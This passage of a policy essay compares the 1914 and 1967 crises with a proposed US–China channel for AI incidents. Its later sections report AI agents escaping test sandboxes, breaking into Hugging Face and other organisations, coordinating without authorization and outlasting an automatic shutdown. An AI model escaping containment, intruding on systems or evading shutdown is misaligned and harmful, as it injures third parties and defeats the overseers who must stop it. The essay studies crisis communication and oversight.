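The most relevant evidence comes from the dispute over Berlin between 1958 and 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers out of the city. For *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018), Katagiri and Min digitized more than 18,000 declassified documents that recorded what Soviet officials said in public and in private, and how determined the White House thought the Soviet leaders were. They then used statistical learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of text, to see which signals changed the White House's opinion. Soviet actions, such as military moves, had the most influence, followed by private statements and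 then public ones.

One explanation is that officials in a crisis receive far more information than they can absorb. A private message is easier to notice because it goes to one recipient about one subject, while public statements are numerous and often meant for somebody else. This could plausibly explain why a complaint from Johnson on the hotline might have had more effect in Moscow than the same complaint from a diplomat.

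*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a survey experiment in which 1,203 American citizens read about imaginary crises whose details varied at random. Public and private threats both made them think the country making the threat was more likely to stand firm, but public threats were slightly more effective.

The two results can be reconciled because people in the survey read one short, clear description at a time, while the White House had to pick the threat out from hundreds of other messages. The survey better isolates the effect of publicity, because the private messages in the Berlin documents may also have differed in content from the public ones. The Berlin study is more useful for judging a hotline, since its subjects were the kind of people who would be reading the messages. But it covers one crisis and one government's impressions, and it does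 not show whether those impressions were right.

Messages between leaders may also be less private than messages between their officials. Min made this point about proposed talks between Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, arguing that both sides are tempted to perform for the public when leaders meet. Bethmann had later readers in mind in 1914, whereas Johnson and Kosygin could be fairly sure in 1967 that nobody would publish their messages soon.

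### How far the two crises can be compared

In 1967, a nuclear war would have done the United States and the Soviet Union far more harm than any gain in the Middle East could make up for, so almost any settlement was better. In Fearon's example, if the cost of fighting rises from $20 to $45, each side will accept any split that gives it more than $5. The danger of nuclear war made it easy for each leader to believe that the other wanted to avoid a clash. But the same danger might have kept both men careful even without the hotline, so it is hard to know how much the hotline helped.

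In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union were also backing other countries rather than fighting each other. Germany and Russia were in the same position on 28 July 1914, when only Austria-Hungary and Serbia were at war, but their alliances and the timetable in Germany's war plan brought them to war with each other four days later. Johnson and Kosygin had no comparable timetable, so they could exchange messages for six days while the fighting continued.

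There are only two cases, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of the hotline. The Soviet records are also thin. Simon and Simon warn that Soviet leaders sometimes wrote documents to justify themselves later, and that useful records of Politburo discussions may not exist. The effects of individual messages, such as the Tsar's cancelled mobilization, are firmer evidence than the fact that one crisis ended in war between the great powers and the other did not.

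### Would a hotline have prevented war in 1914?

Suppose that in July 1914 the Kaiser and the Tsar had shared a tested line between Berlin and St Petersburg, as fast as the one Johnson and Kosygin used.

A hotline might well have helped in July 1914, since a single friendly telegram was enough to delay Russian general mobilization. The Tsar could have told the Kaiser that night what he had cancelled, giving him evidence that his mediation was working. The Tsar could also have explained within minutes what he meant by measures "decided five days ago". He might have asked on 29 July, instead of 1 August, whether German mobilization meant war.

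More time might have helped on 30 July, while Bethmann was trying to restrain Vienna. Žukas thinks the Kaiser's attempts to mediate were genuine, and cites Sean McMeekin's remark that the two monarchs might have averted disaster if they had really held the power they seemed to have.

But they did not have that power, and a faster line would not have given it to them. Žukas himself concludes that the Kaiser had lost any real control of the crisis by the time he came home on 27 July. If Clark is right that both foreign ministries vetted the telegrams, the same officials would have vetted hotline messages. Fischer and Röhl regard the Kaiser's side of the correspondence as a performance, and in that case a hotline would only have sped it up.

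Clearer messages might have made things worse. Pourtalès's plain warning on 29 July pushed Sazonov and the generals towards general mobilization, and after King George's quick correction on 1 August the Kaiser let the march west go ahead. The generals in Berlin and St Petersburg were right to fear each other's armies, because each side was about to become more dangerous and neither could safely wait for the other to finish mobilizing.

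A hotline would probably have delayed the war by a day or two but not prevented it. According to Žukas, Fay thought there was no realistic chance of peace after the Russian mobilization telegrams went out at 6 p.m. on 30 July. With a hotline, the two emperors might have delayed the telegrams until 31 July or 1 August. They would still have needed Austria-Hungary to stop, and its leaders had decided to carry on before they knew that Russia was mobilizing its whole army.

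## The Chinese–American channel for AI incidents

The United States and China already had several emergency lines when they agreed in September 2026 to set up another for AI. The equipment on these lines seems to have worked well enough, but Chinese leaders and officials often did not take the call in a crisis.

### Unanswered calls

In April 1998 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, signed an agreement for a secure telephone link between their presidents. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used it the next month, to discuss India's nuclear tests. The link carried speech, unlike the Moscow–Washington hotline, so both presidents had to be available at the same time.

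On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. Clinton tried to telephone Jiang to apologize, but Jiang did not speak to him until 14 May.

Two years later an accident showed how slow the ordinary route could be. At about 9 a.m. on 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided some 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where Chinese soldiers detained its crew of twenty-four. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, could not reach anyone senior during the day. A Chinese assistant foreign minister saw him that evening, about twelve hours after the collision, and delivered a protest. American diplomats first met the crew on the night of 3 April.

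The Chinese government released the crew after eleven days, once Prueher had signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the unauthorized landing. The two presidents apparently never used their telephone link. The link might not have helped much in the first hours, because the leaders in Beijing probably depended on local naval officers for their account of the collision, and those officers had a strong motive to blame the Americans.

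The two defence ministries agreed on their own line in February 2008, and the ministers first used it that April. It failed after an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had crossed the United States on 4 February 2023. The Pentagon said it immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defence, and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry refused, and explained on 9 February that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talking. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister until 16 April 2024, although the two countries' senior diplomats met in Munich within two weeks of the shootdown.

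Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, said in 2021 that calls on such lines had sometimes rung for hours in an "empty room". One likely reason is that Chinese officials do not want to commit themselves before their leaders have settled on a position, a problem Soviet diplomats also had in 1967. In 2023, by contrast, the ministry used silence as a protest. A government waiting for an answer may find it hard to tell whether silence means protest, indecision or guilt.

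### The seat-belt argument

Chinese officials also have a reasoned objection to hotlines. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near the Chinese coast, while Chinese ones seldom come near the American mainland. According to American officials, their Chinese counterparts compare a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver. A hotline makes the patrols safer for the Americans, who then have less reason to stay away. The Americans may be more careful if they are unsure what would follow an accident.

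The Chinese defence minister Li Shangfu made a similar point at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. He said the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft to keep their distance, and advised other countries to "mind your own business".

American officials reply that the patrols are lawful because they take place in international waters and airspace, and that they will continue with or without a hotline. They also say that much of the danger comes from Chinese pilots who fly too close. Events after August 2022 partly support them. The Chinese government cancelled several military talks that month because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, but the American patrols continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

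Some invented numbers show how much extra risk-taking would be needed to cancel the benefit of a hotline. Suppose there are 1,000 close encounters a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, and that one accident in 20 leads to fighting. The expected number of fights is then

1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

If a hotline halves the chance that an accident leads to fighting, such fighting would occur once every 400 years. The Americans would have to double their patrols to bring the danger back to its original level, which seems unlikely. But this calculation does not fully answer the Chinese objection, because the Chinese government dislikes the patrols even when nothing goes wrong. If a hotline led to 20 per cent more patrols, Chinese officials could reasonably think it had left them worse off, even though the danger of war had fallen.

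They have less reason to object to a channel for AI. Companies in both countries build powerful AI systems, so either government might one day need to explain an accident to the other. The channel could still encourage both to take more risks with their AI projects. A government that thought its rival was ahead might also suspect that the channel would benefit the rival more.

### From Geneva to New York

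American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks.

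Later that year, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump took office. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to who had staffed the talks.

Trump's officials at first had little interest in AI talks with China. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced a powerful model called Mythos, which alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already had in many other areas.

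Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026) that Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit only that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. By July the first talks were planned for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, did not expect the officials to solve any major problems, but thought they might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable models).

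Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

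Four days later the Chinese Commerce Ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So the AI talks had moved from diplomats and security officials to tariff negotiators. Bessent and He knew each other well and met often, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the talks on AI.

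### The two texts of 25 and 26 September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last afternoon, the visit seemed to have produced nothing formal on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, said so. At about 11.30 that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a dialogue and an incident channel. China's Foreign Ministry posted the English version of the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on its website just under seven hours later.

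The Chinese and American governments each published three sentences on AI instead of a joint statement from their leaders. The two versions are almost identical. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both, and the table shows the important parts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
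| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

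The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use his term. The Chinese government used "AI" throughout.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human, so in a dispute, a government that did not want to report a failure of an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident". But Trump uses the term for AI in general, and if it is read that way, the two texts cover the same events.

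The Chinese wording, "in" November, differs only slightly from "by" November, but it is easier to check because it names the month of the meeting. The two governments agree that the channel does not exist yet. Both wrote that they had agreed "to establish" it, and neither gave a date.

Neither text defines an incident, a gap that Berkowitz noticed at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). He also pointed out that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other. Neither text provides for Trump or Xi to use the channel themselves, so it may not be a direct channel between leaders, although some people had compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

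The two governments also had different ideas about where the agreement might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China had given up its broader approach to AI and accepted the American one, which covered only security and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. The Russian agency Sputnik reported the exchange in Chinese (*中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026). Guo's answer suggests that Beijing accepted a narrow agreement without giving up the wider one it wanted.

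### Bessent's account of 10 November

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious AI incidents, and that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the two governments would keep competing but needed to reduce the risks and avoid misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that officials would share testing methods, and that the dialogue would take place in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet the following week.

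A week after the speech, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), also from EconoTimes, found that the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The November talks were due within two weeks but had no announced date.

As Bessent describes the channel, each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This is useful if the government responsible notices the problem first. But the injured government may well notice first, and then it would want to ask a question and get an answer. Nothing either side has published requires the other to answer. Given the record of the older lines, a duty to respond may be the most important thing the officials still have to negotiate.

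### How things stood in early December

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. They were very friendly in public, although three days earlier the American government had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

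Trump told the summit that he opposed global AI rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi wanted the United States and China to work together on security risks and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both versions. Under the narrower version, AI could choose individual targets in an operation that a human had started. Either version would go further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons.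 Like that understanding, it would be very hard to check, because neither government can see how the other's commanders make decisions.

Bessent does not seem to have mentioned the incident channel, although nine days before the Shenzhen meeting he had presented it as a purpose of the talks. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that a separate November round had taken place, or what it had produced. Officials may have met without publicity or counted the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange. There is also no sign that the channel is operating. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two governments were advancing the dialogue and the channel.

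Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Who should answer?

The governments could give the channel to a desk of technical specialists, connect it to the leaders, or use a line they already have.

A technical desk would suit Bessent's description best. Its staff would be on duty day and night and send short messages in an agreed form. Washington and Moscow opened similar desks, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1988, and their staff have since exchanged thousands of notices, many of them about missile launches. Most of these notices are routine. This regular traffic shows the operators that the line works and makes an unusual message easy to spot.

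There is also a model for the missing rules. In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China and the United States both joined. It includes the main things that the AI agreement lacks:

- A threshold: a government must report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety.
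- Contents: the report must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and later the likely cause and spread.
- Staffing: each government names a contact point that is available at all times.
- A duty to respond: a government that has reported an accident should promptly answer requests for more information, as far as it reasonably can.

A similar threshold for AI would be harder to write. Neighbouring countries can measure radioactivity, as Swedish technicians did in 1986 before the Soviet government admitted anything. The effects of an AI system are harder to recognize, and a government may need days to establish that an AI system carried out a break-in and whose system it was. The threshold Bessent proposed in September, an effect on national security, leaves each government to judge its own case. Governments tend to define national security more narrowly when they would have to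 give information than when they want to receive it.

The specialists would also depend on AI companies to tell them what had happened, and they could not promise what their government would do next. Only people close to the leader could make such promises, which is the main argument for a leaders' line. In 1967, Johnson gave Kosygin an assurance about American aircraft that an engineer at a notification desk could not have given.

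Trump and Xi already have a telephone link, and the delay in 1999 happened because a leader would not take the call. A president also needs somebody to explain the facts before he calls, and the facts of an AI incident are likely to be more technical than the position of a ship. A line between leaders is most useful when their officials have already exchanged the basic information.

The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project addresses the technical side of this problem, aiming to build a global communications system robust enough to keep working in a conflict. For AI, Kelly and colleagues put more emphasis on practice, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis. They are probably right to worry more about habits than equipment, since the Chinese lines failed for political reasons. But regular contact does not guarantee that a call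 will be accepted. The Chinese and American defence ministries had used their line for almost fifteen years when Wei refused Austin's call.

Using an existing line would be quickest. Besides the presidential and defence lines, Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 on a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime, and some AI incidents would look much like cybercrime. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also announced in September that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A military line would suit explaining an AI failure in a weapon, but not reporting that a private company had lost control of a model, because a call from a general might make an accident look like an attack. China has also cut military contacts first when relations worsen, as in 2022.

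The new channel may end up with Bessent and He by default, since they have led the talks so far. Both can reach their leaders, but this arrangement would repeat part of the mistake that Brookings found in Geneva unless both appoint technical staff who can talk to each other directly. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. A permanent desk would be a modest example, and its staff could stay in place when a Treasury secretary left office, which nobody managed to arrange for the Geneva talks.

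## What a direct channel could do in a crisis over an AI project

There is no public record of a crisis between two governments over an AI project, so any account of one is partly guesswork. But events in the summer of 2026 provided good evidence about how AI systems escape from tests and how long their owners take to notice and explain what happened.

### An agent breaks into the other country's systems

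In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. (An AI agent is an AI system that works through long tasks on a computer by itself.) The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The agents got out anyway. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company in New York that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems. OpenAI later published a technical report that includes these times, all in UTC:

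| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 12.06 a.m. | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11 July, 4.38 a.m. | They obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server. |
| 11 July, 4.07 p.m. | They run their own commands on a Hugging Face server. |
| 13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data are safe. |
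| 19 July, 12.03 p.m. | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert. |
| 19 July, 5.37 p.m. | OpenAI staff begin to stop the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The alert went off six days after the intrusion ended, and it concerned activity in OpenAI's own network. If American officials had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was behind the attack, the company could honestly have said that it knew of no connection. Hugging Face knew only that the attack looked too advanced for a lone human hacker, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages without authorization and that about 700 of them had joined the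 attack.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, and by the next day it had found that its models had broken into three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incidents to April. The company notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

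Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their tests, because a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the tests connected. The instructions told the models that they were offline, and most of the time they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had not chosen those systems, which could have been in any country.

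A foreign investigator would find such a case hard to interpret, because Anthropic did tell its model to break into a computer and steal a secret, but meant an imaginary computer.

None of these reports mentions a victim in China, but Chinese officials were paying attention. In May and June OpenAI's agents had also turned a German programmers' website into a message board. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of State Security publicly described this as a failure of safeguards on 17 September. The ministry might react more strongly if American agents got into a Chinese bank.

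Suppose that an American company's agent has broken into a Chinese cloud provider. A useful first message from Washington would cover these points:

- Whose system it is, who was running it, and whether any government was involved.
- What it reached, with the times of the first and last known access.
- Whether it has stopped, and who has confirmed this.
- Traces to check, such as account names, network addresses and stolen passwords that the victim can look for in its own records.
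- What nobody knows yet, and when the next message will come.

The traces would be the strongest reason to believe the message. On 20 July OpenAI found passwords for Hugging Face's systems among files its agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords during its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company held records that the other could not easily have invented, so they could quickly agree that they were probably investigating the same attack. Two governments could compare records in this way, and the message could then be checked, much as Johnson's message about the American carriers could be.

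The question of whose system it is may have several answers. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran a hacking test with internet access deliberately switched on. Models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the limits of the test. OpenAI's model used an access token, a kind of password, that the other company's agent had left in public view (OpenAI, 2026). A victim who traced the token could have blamed the wrong company. If the victim had asked whether a government was involved, a truthful answer would have been that the British government was accidentally involved, through its test.

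The first message will also be incomplete. OpenAI found more affected organizations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes corrections from both companies. Johnson took a similar risk in his message about the Liberty, when he described the aircraft's purpose to Kosygin more firmly than their orders justified. If the sender says at the start what is still unknown, a later correction will look less like an admission of guilt.

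The timetable below follows the imaginary break-in through its first day. The times are guesses, but several have a precedent.

| Beijing time | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The Chinese company finds an intruder. | None |
| 1 p.m. | It isolates the affected machines. | The British institute contained its incident about an hour after detecting it. |
| 2 p.m. | Beijing asks Washington whether the intruder is American, and sends traces. | None |
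| 2.30 p.m. | Washington says it has the question and will answer by 9 p.m. | None |
| 8.30 p.m. | The American company has found the agent and begun to stop it. | OpenAI took about 5½ hours from its alert to begin stopping the test. |
| 9 p.m. | Washington sends its first full message. | None |
| Noon the next day | Technicians in both countries have compared traces. | OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations the day after the alert. |

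This is optimistic, because OpenAI already had an alert from its own network, whereas Washington would first have to find the right company. When it is noon in Beijing in summer, it is midnight in Washington and 9 p.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the engineers who could identify the agent might be asleep.

The short reply at 2.30 p.m. could matter as much as the full one. Chinese officials would spend the next six hours considering whether to retaliate, and they would at least know that somebody was working on an answer. Washington should not use that first reply to deny responsibility, because it would not yet know whether the denial was true.

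*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the research group IAPS, would keep attribution out of the channel. The channel would carry technical facts about shared risks, such as malfunctions and thefts by criminals, and clearly hostile acts by a state would go elsewhere. This could protect the channel from political quarrels. But at 2 p.m. nobody knows whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, so a desk that follows this rule still has to accept the question. The proposal's definition of an incident is also narrow. It requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response, so the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified.

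### A threat of sabotage

A government might also fear what a rival's AI project is about to produce, and threaten to damage it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

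Hendrycks and his co-authors start from the idea that a state with AI far more capable than any human might be able to disarm its rivals, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore not wait for it to succeed, and they could interfere because the most advanced projects depend on large, vulnerable data centres. They could begin with spying and covert interference in a training run (the long computation that produces a model), go on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb the buildings. A state that expects this has less reason to race for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

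Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses a main objection, which is that a rival cannot easily tell when to act. A nuclear missile launch is fairly hard to mistake, but an AI project might become dangerous because of a better algorithm that changes nothing visible from outside.

Some invented numbers show how serious this could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival's project is really close to a decisive advantage. Intelligence analysts would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of such cases, but also in 20 per cent of cases where the project is not close. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is correct is

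0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04/0.23, or about 17 per cent.

About five alarms in six would be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend more openness between rivals, including inspections. This would reduce false alarms, but it would require governments that were threatening each other to cooperate.

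Leaders could use a direct channel to send a threat, terms and a deadline, as Kosygin did over the hotline on 10 June 1967. He demanded that Israel stop fighting, and he could ask Damascus whether the fighting had stopped. But if one government demands that another stop a training run, the other can reply "we have stopped" just as easily when it hasn't, and the channel offers no way to check.

Researchers have looked for other evidence of what an AI project is doing. Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellites and informants need none from the suspected government, inspections need its permission, and monitoring through the chips needs rules about the hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips save occasional snapshots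 of the model they are training. Inspectors could later repeat short stretches of the computation to check the company's records.

The table shows what each kind of evidence could establish. The times are rough estimates based on what each method requires.

| Evidence | What it could show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, including heat | A known data centre has shut down | Hours to days |
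| Inspectors on site | Particular chips are switched off or sealed | Days to weeks, once both governments agree on access |
| Snapshots and repeated computations | The chips did the work the company declared | Weeks, if the company has kept suitable records |
| Monitoring devices on or inside chips | What the chips are doing now | Perhaps minutes, but only after years of preparation |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches, three based on hardware and three on people, that they think states could eventually combine to check large AI projects. But they warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

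In a crisis today, a government could therefore prove fairly quickly that it had switched off a whole data centre, but not that it had stopped one training run in a data centre that was still operating. A company could halt the run and use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and satellite images would show little difference. Switching everything off would be expensive, but it might be the only proof available before the deadline.

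Even a model's owner can be wrong about whether all work with it has stopped. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models behind most of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July the company found and shut down another version from the same family. Finding it took six more days even though OpenAI had complete access to its own systems and strong reason to look carefully, advantages that foreign inspectors would lack.

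Incomplete checks can still delay a training run. Suppose a run on 100,000 chips has ten days left. If inspectors seal 90,000 of the chips and the company secretly continues on the other 10,000, the run will take another 100 days. This gives the two governments three months to negotiate, though it does nothing about models the company has already trained.

A deadline has to leave enough time for the check that the sender demands. On 31 July 1914 Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop all its military measures, although the Tsar had already said that stopping them was technically impossible. A twelve-hour deadline for proving that a training run has stopped would be just as useless. A direct channel could help by letting the two sides agree, before the deadline runs out, on what would count as proof.

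A direct channel could also help with accidents that look like sabotage. On 4 July 2026 OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed, and the next day staff found an unauthorized user and signs that someone had taken over the system. They traced this to the company's own tests. If a foreign government had threatened to sabotage OpenAI the day before, the same evidence would have looked like the start of the attack. The accused government would want a fast way to deny responsibility, and preferably to help find the cause.

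### Leaders who cannot speak for their companies

Any assurance about an AI project depends on somebody in government knowing what the company is doing, and in July even OpenAI's managers did not know. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. During the response to the failure of 4 July, the managers in charge still did not realize how much the agents were communicating with each other. Most of the later attack came from a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. If a president had asked the company's chief executive about it in early July, the chief executive might have answered honestly but been completely wrong.

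Companies may also keep quiet about what they do know. For weeks, while it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had used the German website, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

It is less certain that a company would obey. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the American government ordered it to restrict foreign access. Brookings explains that the company then withdrew the model from the public altogether. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed two weeks later to make it available again. The government clearly has power over a released model, but an unreleased one is harder to control because officials first have to know that it exists. OpenAI has promised to halt development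 if a model reaches the company's highest risk level before adequate safeguards are ready, but Fortune (2026) notes that American law does not require this.

A company that is willing to stop may still fail to do so in time. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models until it had fixed the fault and done more testing. A foreign government would have had little evidence of the pause besides the company's announcement.

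Xi could order a Chinese company to stop distributing a dangerous model, but even if the company obeyed within an hour, neither he nor the company could recall the copies already in use. Brookings points out that almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge.

The rulers of 1914 made promises with similar weaknesses. The Kaiser offered the Tsar mediation that depended on Austria-Hungary's cooperation. On 1 August he ordered his army to turn east, and Moltke told him that it could not. A president who orders a company to stop might also be told by its engineers that it cannot. The president would be worse off than the Kaiser in one respect, because Moltke worked for the government and knew what his army was doing.

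An honest mistake can do as much damage as a lie. If a president denies that any American company is responsible for an attack, and evidence the next day shows that one was, the denial will look like General Yanushkevich's false word of honour about Russian mobilization. Promising only what the government itself can do would be safer. A president could say, "We have ordered the company to stop, and our officials will report from its offices by six o'clock." The president can probably keep that promise, and the other side can at least see whether the report arrives on time.

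For this the government needs technical staff who already know the companies. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that has agreements with the leading American companies to test models before release. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI there. Karson and Koh admit that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for companies to report incidents, but they would set up the channel anyway because building such systems may take too long. They are probably right, since even an office that has to telephone ten companies is better than none, though its first answers will often be late or wrong.

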